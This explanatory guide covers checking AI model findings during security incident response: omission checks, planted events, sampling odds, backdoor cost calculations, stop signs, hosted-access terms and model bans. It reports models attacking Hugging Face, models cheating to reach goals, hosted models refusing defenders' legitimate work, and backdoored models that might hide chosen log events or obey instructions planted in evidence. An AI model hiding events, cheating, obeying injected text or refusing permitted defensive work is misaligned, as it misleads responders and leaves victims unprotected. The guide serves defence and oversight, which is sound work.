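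Some claims need more than one kind of record. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web log that shows a request to read a server's password file and a reply with the success code 200. This proves only that the request arrived. An operating system record is needed to show that the command ran, and a network traffic record to show that the data came back. Even with all three kinds of record, the best of eight models correctly judged an attack's progress only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

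Records that the intruder could not alter are the most useful for checking the model's findings. If an outside provider's traffic records show that 4 gigabytes left a machine and the model's timeline accounts for 1 gigabyte, the team still has 3 gigabytes to explain.

Responders should also repeat any decoding with ordinary tools. A team that gets a key from its model, as Hugging Face did, can use it in a short script to decode the payloads and compare the output with the model's byte by byte. The script should report how many payloads it decoded and how many it failed to decode. Without those counts, responders might not notice if the model decoded nine payloads correctly and left out a tenth.

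### Finding what the model left out

Checking a report's claims can expose invented findings, but not missing ones. To find omissions, the team has to start from the log. It can require the model to put every entry into exactly one of three groups:

entries in the log = attacker's + ordinary + unresolved

A fixed program counts the entries and lists any ID that is missing or appears twice. In the hospital example, the program would detect the problem if the model had left the backup account's two entries out of all three groups. If the model had put them under "ordinary", the totals would match and the program would not detect the error. The team should therefore also list every account that was active during the intrusion and have a person look at the ones the model cleared.

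Another check is to plant known events in the working copy of the log and see whether the model reports them. The events should look real, and the answer list should stay outside the sandbox. The team must never add them to the original evidence, and must remove them from the findings afterwards. If the model reports all 20 planted events, its miss rate for events of that kind is probably below 14 per cent, because

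(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Results on planted events reveal little about how the model handles events that don't resemble them. A backdoor might respond to something specific to this intruder, such as the odd version number in the hospital's log. The team can copy that feature into some of the planted events. If the model reports the planted events without the version number but omits those with it, the team has found a serious fault.

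### What a random sample can catch

The team can also draw events at random from the original log and check by hand how the model handled each one. If the model mishandled a share *p* of all events, a sample of *n* events includes at least one of them with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the model's error rate is 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 events has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At that rate, the model would make about 170 mistakes in a log of 17,000 events.

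Now suppose that the model handled everything correctly except for five events that it hid. Each has a chance of 300 in 17,000 of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 17,000)⁵ ≈ 0.085.

For a 95 per cent chance, the team would have to check about 7,660 events. At 30 seconds each, that would take 64 hours, compared with two and a half hours for 300. Random sampling therefore works well for detecting a careless model but poorly for detecting one that hides a few chosen events.

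An attacker who could hide only a few events would probably choose the ones that matter most afterwards, so the team should concentrate its checks on those:

- **Credentials:** new access tokens, password changes, reads of stored keys, and logins from unfamiliar places or software.
- **Persistence:** new accounts, scheduled tasks, services, remote-login keys and changes to startup files.
- **Data theft:** new archives, large outgoing transfers and connections to destinations the company has not used before.

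People should write these searches and run them with ordinary software, on both the original log and the decoded payloads. Suppose the searches return 1,000 events, including all five hidden ones. Checking 300 of these at random gives about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one hidden event, compared with 8.5 per cent before for the same effort. Checking all 1,000 takes a little over eight hours and should find all five.

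If the searches catch only three of the hidden events, the chance with 300 checks falls to about 66 per cent. An intruder may also have used a method that nobody thought to search for. Some random checks of the remaining log are still worthwhile. The model should not be able to learn which events the team will check.

### Reviewing a proposed action

Where the model is allowed to propose changes, a person has to decide whether each one is justified. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, warn that people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work. The responder should therefore read the evidence about the target before the model's argument. Human involvement helps when people are actively involved in the work. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites earlier research in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key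 details and introduced errors, while summaries that people helped produce were more reliable.

The reviewer should find at least one trusted record that links the exact machine, account or address to the intruder. One record may be enough for an action that causes little disruption and is easy to undo, such as ending a staff member's login session. The team should have stronger evidence before isolating a hospital's main database. Waiting can also do harm, as Sonnet 4.5's 15 inactive episodes showed, so the team should set these standards before an incident.

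The effects of an action provide another check on the finding behind it. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) presents an agent that predicts alerts and makes a new plan when the actual alerts differ. Responders can make the same comparison by hand. If blocking an address was supposed to stop the intruder's traffic and the traffic continues, the finding was wrong or incomplete.

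### A second model as a check

A second model is most useful for producing leads. The team can give it the same log, without the first model's report, and ask for its own list of compromised accounts. If it lists the hospital's backup account and the first model did not, a responder can read the two log entries to determine whether the account was compromised. Responders should rely on the evidence rather than a vote among models, because two related models could outvote a third that is right.

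Agreement is much weaker evidence, particularly when both models report that nothing else happened. The chance that both miss an event is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses | first misses).

Suppose each of two models misses 30 per cent of persistence mechanisms. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 9 per cent. But if the second model misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, adding it only reduces the share missed from 30 per cent to 24 per cent.

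Two models could make the same error for several reasons. One model may be a conversion of the other, or may have been trained on its answers, as the Llama-based model was on DeepSeek-R1's. Models from unrelated developers may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. They may also have learned the same habits. All eight models in Barnes's extended test began with nearly the same sequence of steps, whatever the scenario.

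The evidence can also mislead both models. A false log entry or a disguised instruction might fool both, and a harness that cuts off a long file hides the end from both. Yun and colleagues make a related point about missing links, which agreement between two models can't supply.

The second model should therefore come from a different developer and share no known ancestry with the first. It should run in a separate harness and, where possible, read the evidence in a different form, such as a table of logins instead of the raw log. A hosted model may be the most independent choice, but the team would have to send it evidence, and it might refuse the work.

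Responders should expect many small disagreements. In *SecRespond*, each pair of the three graders gave the same score on only 72 to 75 per cent of checkpoints, despite detailed marking rules. The team can save time by asking both models for lists of accounts, addresses and files instead of general summaries, and by starting with differences that involve credentials, persistence or stolen data.

### Patches, scripts and detection rules

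Before reading a patch, the reviewer should write down what it is supposed to change, then check that every altered line serves that purpose. A new software library, an outside address or a changed permission needs an explanation. The team should then confirm that the original attack works on the old version and fails on the patched one, and try several variations of the attack.

The reviewer should also test what an unauthorised user can do, for example by logging in as one test user and requesting another's data. Hirundo's study showed that a code scanner is no substitute for this test. Responders should leave their organisation's name out of coding requests, in case the name affects how secure the code is.

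A detection rule needs testing against the known attack, altered versions of it, and at least a week of normal activity. A rule that flags programs running from the folder /tmp, for example, would miss the same program running from /var/tmp. The reviewer should read the rule's exceptions first, because one harmless-looking line can keep the rule from catching an attacker. An exception for backup accounts would have hidden the hospital's intruder.

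Scripts that sort or decode evidence can leave out entries without warning. Programmers and models often write code that skips lines it can't read, which keeps the script running but loses evidence. The script should count the lines it reads, keeps and rejects, and save the rejected ones. The team can first test it on a small file with known answers.

### When to stop using the model

One missed event is not a reason to stop, since every model in these tests made mistakes. The team should stop if it sees any of these signs:

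| Sign | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The model's files or settings no longer match the approved copy | All work since the last successful check |
| The model attempts a command or connection that its task does not require | All work from that session; also replace every credential the model could read |
| The model follows an instruction in the evidence | All work since it read that text, including notes it saved |
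| An irrelevant detail, such as the company's name, repeatedly changes the findings | Every case that contains the detail |
| The model misses far more known events than it did in earlier tests | Every list it made of accounts, persistence mechanisms and stolen data |

The team needs a threshold for the last sign. If the model missed 10 per cent of events in replays of old incidents, it should miss about two of 20 planted events. It would by chance miss six or more only about 1 per cent of the time, so six misses would justify stopping.

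The team should first withdraw the model's credentials and save the weights, the agent's memory, the settings and the logs, which it will need to find the cause. It should not rely on the model's own explanation. Switching to another model may not help, because the cause may be in the log or the agent's notes, which the new model would also read.

The replacement, whether a model or a person, should work from the original evidence, not the first model's summaries. It should start with the accounts, machines and files that the first model cleared, because that is where a hidden intruder would be. It should then check the actions responders took on the first model's advice and any code that model wrote that is already in use. If the fault is in the weights, the team must also reopen earlier incidents in which it used them.

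Responders can rely on a finding if a person has already traced it to original records that establish it. This check isn't enough for the claim that the intruder touched no other accounts, because that claim depends on everything the model read and dismissed.

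## Deciding how much assurance to buy when time is short

An intruder can keep working while responders check a model, so a check is worth doing only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. How long a team should spend checking depends on how much harm each hour of delay would cause and what else the team could use to read the evidence.

### Five ways to get the evidence read

| Option | Delay before it starts | Refusals | Who else sees the evidence | Hardware | Main remaining risk |
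|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model approved in advance | Under an hour | Known from trials | Nobody | More than 400 gigabytes of memory for a model like GLM-5.2 | A backdoor or bias that the tests missed |
| Unapproved open-weight model under tight isolation | A few hours | Unknown until the team tries it | Nobody, if the isolation holds | The same | Omissions that nobody has measured |
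| Hosted model with special access | Minutes with approval, unknown without it | Fewer, but some remain | The provider | None | Losing access during the incident |
| Smaller model of better-known origin | Under an hour, if installed | Depends on the model | Nobody | One or two graphics cards | More ordinary mistakes |
| People with ordinary tools | None | None | Nobody | Ordinary computers | Slowness and fatigue |

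People can and should start reading the logs immediately, whatever else the team uses. At 30 seconds per entry, reading the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log would take about 147 hours, or 29 hours for each of five analysts. They would still need scripts to decode the disguised parts.

The first two options may use the same weights. With approval, the team also knows how the model behaves on the team's past cases. Without that knowledge, the team can still get useful leads from the model, because a person can check each one and a false lead wastes only a few minutes. But the team has no basis for relying on the model when it classifies an account as clean.

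Many teams can't run the largest models. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion weights would be enough for a victim without a large server. A quantised build of that model needs about 13.5 gigabytes, plus working space, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, but didn't say how fast. Speed matters because a model that takes two days to process the log saves little time.

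A smaller model with published training data would probably miss more, so a team can give it narrow jobs, such as listing new accounts and scheduled tasks, and leave the harder decoding to people.

### What special access to a hosted model includes

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that reduces refusals for defenders whose identity and work the company has checked. In June 2026 the programme had two levels above ordinary access. The lower level, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, covered most defensive work, including malware analysis and detection rules. The higher level used a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as authorised penetration tests. Responders reading an attacker's log would normally need only the lower level. OpenAI has released newer models since, so a team should confirm which models its approval covers.

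The terms permit incident response, but several conditions matter in an emergency:

- **Approval:** OpenAI reviews each request and may ask about the organisation, its security work and the account it will use. Applicants also go through an identity check with a government-issued document.
- **Refusals:** some safeguards stay on. If OpenAI's filters block a clearly defensive request, the customer can send support the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task.
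- **Data:** approval doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no copy of what the customer sends. The customer has to arrange that separately.
- **Accounts:** the team needs a workspace for internal security work only. A company whose own products run on OpenAI's models can't use the same workspace for both.
- **Outside help:** an approved company can't lend its access to a victim. It may analyse systems that it doesn't own if it has explicit authorisation. A firm that sells incident response should ask OpenAI beforehand how these two rules apply to its clients.

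Under OpenAI's terms as of August 2026, a customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone else has used its approved credentials, and OpenAI can then suspend access at its sole discretion. If an intruder steals a victim's credentials, the victim might therefore lose access to the model when it reports the theft. Keeping the credentials outside the victim's ordinary login system makes this less likely.

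Customers also have to cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. OpenAI has a separate tier for government work, but a company can't use that tier for general corporate security.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, which in July 2026 passed cybersecurity queries to an older model, as Soni and Singh (2026) reported in *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns*. A customer could therefore get an answer from a weaker model than the one it had chosen. Before relying on any hosted model, a team should ask the provider for written answers about model substitution, data retention, outside responders and suspension.

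### The price of an hour

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose each hour of an unfinished investigation costs a company $50,000. Its analysts would need 48 hours to work through the evidence by hand and 6 hours with a model, so the model saves 42 hours:

42 × $50,000 = $2.1 million.

Now suppose that a backdoor would cost the company $20 million if it fired. If *q* is the chance of that happening, using the model is worthwhile on average as long as

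*q* × $20 million < $2.1 million, so *q* < 10.5%.

The break-even chance of 10.5 per cent applies to a backdoor that fires during this incident. It is the product of two chances:

*q* = *P*(backdoor) × *P*(this incident triggers it | backdoor).

If the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent and the chance that this incident would trigger it at 20 per cent, then *q* is 1 per cent. Using 5 per cent for *q* would overstate the risk fivefold.

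At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000. A scan that catches 80 per cent of backdoors would remove $160,000 of it, so the company could afford to wait

$160,000 ÷ $50,000 = 3.2 hours

for the result. If isolation first cuts the possible loss from $20 million to $2 million, the same scan removes only $16,000. That is worth 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes.

Isolation reduces the expected loss by $180,000, so it is worth up to 3.6 hours of delay. Unlike a scan, it also helps against prompt injection and planted notes, so a team with time for only one of the two should isolate the model. A team that has built the isolated system in advance loses almost no time during the attack.

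The 3.2-hour figure holds only if the team has an equally good replacement ready when the scan raises an alarm. Without one, every alarm costs the team the $2.1 million that the model would have saved. The scan would correctly flag a backdoored model in 4 per cent of cases (80 per cent of 5 per cent), so giving up the model in those cases costs an average of $84,000 per scan. That reduces the scan's value from $160,000 to $76,000, which justifies about an hour and a half of delay. A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent would cancel the remaining value, and the published trials of scanners are too small to rule out a rate that high.

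Responders also don't have to wait for the scan to finish before they start using the model. It can start reading while the scan runs on a second copy of the weights, provided that responders hold back any decision that depends on the model until the scan finishes. This requires enough hardware for two copies, since the scan and the investigation would compete for a single server.

The same method can compare a large model with a smaller one that the team trusts more. Suppose the chance of the intruder returning rises from 5 to 10 per cent because the smaller model makes more mistakes, and a return would cost $5 million. Using the smaller model then adds $250,000 to the expected loss, which is more than the $200,000 the company would expect to lose to a backdoor even if it ran the larger model without isolation.

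### When the answer changes

The break-even chance is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change from the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Delay costs $10,000 an hour | 2.1% |
| The model saves 10 hours | 2.5% |
| A triggered backdoor costs $100 million | 2.1% |
| All three of these changes | 0.1% |
| Isolation cuts the loss to $2 million | Above 100% |

The last row means that the time saved would be worth more than the possible loss even if a backdoor were certain to fire. No sensible responder would keep using a model with such a backdoor. The result depends entirely on the $2 million estimate of the loss that remains after isolation, and isolation doesn't stop people from acting on a false finding. If the team can't defend that estimate, it should use a larger one.

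The hours saved are the easiest input to measure, because a team can time a rehearsal. The chance of a backdoor, *q*, is the hardest, and a team that is unsure of it should average the possible values instead of picking one in the middle. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, and without isolation the scan is worth about 16 hours of delay.

Average losses are also a poor guide when harm is irreversible. The calculation treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000, which makes no sense for a company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt. A hospital can't offset a patient's death against time saved. Such organisations can set a limit in advance on the probability of irreversible harm, for example a one in 10,000 chance of permanently losing patient records, and reject any option that exceeds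 it. No test of a model can establish a probability that low, so the hospital would have to meet its limit by restricting the model's permissions and keeping offline backups. The same limit should apply to waiting, which can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if the intruder is about to publish the records.

An attacker with links to the model's supplier may know the trigger for a backdoor. If that raises the chance of triggering one from 20 to 90 per cent, *q* rises from 1 to 4.5 per cent, which is still below the break-even chance of 10.5 per cent. But if the links also give the team reason to raise its estimate of the chance that a backdoor exists from 5 to 15 per cent, *q* becomes 13.5 per cent and the team should stop using the model. Isolating the model is less reassuring here, because a spy would benefit most from the model leaving an account out of its findings, which isolation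 does not prevent. A model from an unrelated developer is the better choice, if the team has one ready.

Responders rarely know in the first hours who the attacker is. Hugging Face found out only later that its intruder was a set of OpenAI models. If its responders had used a hosted OpenAI model to analyze the evidence, they would have sent it to the company whose models had attacked them.

### The US order on DeepSeek

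Some teams can't choose freely because a government has already restricted certain models. On 20 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order against products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes at length. Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and services and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't cover national security systems.

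The order is dated 24 July, almost three months before it became public. An agency can request an exception within 60 days if, for example, removal would affect critical work, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides on requests. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an audit by a largely automated news site, the 60 days ended on 22 September if they ran from the order's date.

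The order does not make clear whether it covers weights that an agency runs itself. The Stochastic Parrot found that the order never uses the word "weights" and does not define "implementations". Most of the risks it lists concern DeepSeek's own service, such as servers in China, data from user accounts and the prompts that employees type. Those risks mostly disappear when an agency runs the weights on an isolated machine. But the order also warns that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which could apply to a downloaded model.

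DeepSeek makes and releases the weights, so the plain reading of "DeepSeek products" includes them wherever they run. A model another company built from them probably counts as a third-party product. An agency that wants to use either should get a written answer from CISA before an incident. The order names DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not by itself prohibit Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The underlying regulation is clearer for companies. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a removal order covers "executive agency information systems". The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2020), which introduced the rule, explains that the rule doesn't require anyone to remove a product from a non-federal system, except where an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products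 from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. A private company in Hugging Face's position could therefore run even DeepSeek's weights, unless a federal contract prevented it.

Contractors have to check each contract for restrictions on the models they can use, and not only Chinese ones. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* describes a US appeals court ruling that backed the Defense Department's decision to remove Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain. Lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A defence contractor that had planned to use Claude in an emergency would need another option.

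Other countries' rules cover more of private industry. Taiwan's order of January 2025 applies to critical infrastructure as well as government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. A power company there could face a restriction that an American one does not.

### Arguments over openness and bans

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for open models in defence. Ng points out that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open one helped. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed instructions on harming people, but compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends mainly on how people use it, and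 argues that openness exposes problems to scrutiny.

The comparison covers misuse by the person holding the tool, but not hidden behaviour added by the model's maker or someone else in the supply chain. Open weights help somewhat with hidden behaviour, because they let outsiders run the experiments on Chinese models' code more freely. Outsiders still can't inspect most developers' training data.

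Hugging Face's written position did not oppose safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Delangue, went further on social media, and Soni and Singh report that he wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones".

Hosted providers are wary of loosening their restrictions because, according to Soni and Singh, attackers in recent breaches tricked models into helping by presenting the work as legitimate defence. OpenAI writes on its application page that its models make defenders more effective, but that criminals could also use them to expand their operations. The company therefore asks applicants for identification and details of their work, though it doesn't expect these checks to stop all misuse.

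Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, favoured giving different users different levels of capability and opposed simply removing the guardrails. Special-access programmes already do this, so the practical problem is whether a victim can get access quickly enough.

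Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure. It cites the results of its coding tests. It also points out that China has approved no leading American model for public use, and argues that a US restriction would therefore only match what China already does. Finally, it argues that removing the models now would cost far less than removing them after companies have built them into their products.

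The reciprocity argument concerns trade and fairness, and has no bearing on whether a particular file contains a backdoor. The cost argument applies better to software that companies use for years than to a model that a response team runs for a weekend on a disposable machine. Booz Allen's main concern is code that models write, which can stay in use long after the model is removed. But it also advises infrastructure operators to remove Chinese models that perform operational tasks, which could include incident response.

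It is less strict with other companies, advising them to keep untrusted foreign models out of sensitive programming work unless someone has tested the models independently, a contract controls their use and the company monitors them continuously. A team that hosts a model itself could meet the testing and monitoring conditions. The contract is harder to arrange because someone who downloads free weights usually has only a licence, and nobody is obliged to repair faults. A paid support agreement with the developer or an outside supplier might help.

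In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the think tank Chatham House opposes a British ban, arguing that it would fall hardest on companies that can't afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It notes that the model that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company. AISI found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. Chatham House concludes that the ability to evaluate models matters more than where they come from.

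The attack shows that an American origin doesn't make a model safe, but it provides no evidence about the safety of Chinese weights. Evaluation can't yet establish that they are safe either, because no current test can rule out a hidden backdoor. The case for a ban is stronger where a model writes code for a weapons system or can act without approval, and weaker where an isolated model suggests leads that people check, particularly if most of the log would otherwise go unread.

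### Months ahead

Preparation takes checks out of the emergency, so the team can afford far more of them. Suppose the company in the example has a 10 per cent chance of a serious intrusion each year, and would be unable to run a model at all without preparation. Being ready is then worth up to

0.10 × $2.1 million = $210,000 a year.

That figure helps a company choose hardware. It can buy a server, share one with similar organisations, or rent one from a cloud provider. A rented server is cheaper to keep in reserve, but may not be available when many companies are under attack at once. The team should rent it through an account not linked to the company's main login system, and should count the cloud provider among those who could reach the evidence. The company could also use a server it already has for other AI work, if someone has the authority to clear it within minutes.

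In the months before an incident, the team should:

1. confirm with its lawyers which models its contracts, regulators and data-protection duties allow;
2. approve one main model and one backup from an unrelated developer, and store both offline;
3. apply for special access to a hosted model, even if it expects never to use it;
4. agree on the hourly cost of delay, the worst acceptable loss and who can approve an exception;
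5. rehearse at least twice a year.

A useful rehearsal starts without warning, preferably at a weekend, with the people who would be on call. The organisers turn off the ordinary login system and give the team the log of an old intrusion. They time how long the team takes to reach its first correct finding, and compare that with the time taken by a group working by hand. In one exercise, the main model should be unavailable. In another, the organisers should remove one of the accounts listed in the model's findings and see whether anyone notices.

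The team should keep the approved version of a model until its successor has passed the same tests, even though new versions appear every few months and are usually more capable. It should never switch during an incident just to get a better score. Reviewing the choice every six months would keep the team from falling too far behind. Security updates to the inference server can't always wait that long, so after each one the team can rerun a few old cases to check that the results haven't changed.

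### The first hour

With an approved model and an isolated system ready, the first hour could go like this:

| Minutes | Responders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Start containment and save the logs | One person connects the offline copy and checks its hashes |
| 10–25 | Revoke credentials known to be stolen, and copy the evidence | Load the weights and confirm that the sandbox has no route out |
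| 25–40 | Set the model's level of authority for this case | Solve one short case with known answers while a program replaces secrets in the evidence |
| 40–60 | Check the first leads against the original log | Search for stolen credentials, persistence and data theft before building the full timeline |

Containment should never wait for the model. If the hashes don't match or the test case goes badly, the person in charge of the model should switch to the backup without trying to find the cause.

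A team with no approved model can still get one running, but should expect to lose a few hours. One person downloads the weights to a clean machine from the developer's official account. Another sets up the sandbox and blocks its network traffic, while a third asks a hosted provider for special access. Everyone else continues the response by hand. When the model is ready, it should only read and summarise, and the team should treat its answers as leads until it has tested the model on a case with known answers.

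### After the intruder is out

Before closing the case, the team should hash the model's files again and read the record of blocked connections and commands. It should confirm that it has revoked every credential in the evidence, including any that appeared only after decoding. People or the backup model should also recheck the accounts and machines the main model cleared. If the team used an unapproved model, it should finish the slow checks it postponed, such as comparing a quantised build with the original weights.

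Within a few weeks, the company can add the incident to its test cases and replace its estimates with measurements. If the model saved 10 hours instead of the expected 42, the break-even chance in the example falls from 10.5 to 2.5 per cent. It would then have much less reason to accept an unapproved model next time.
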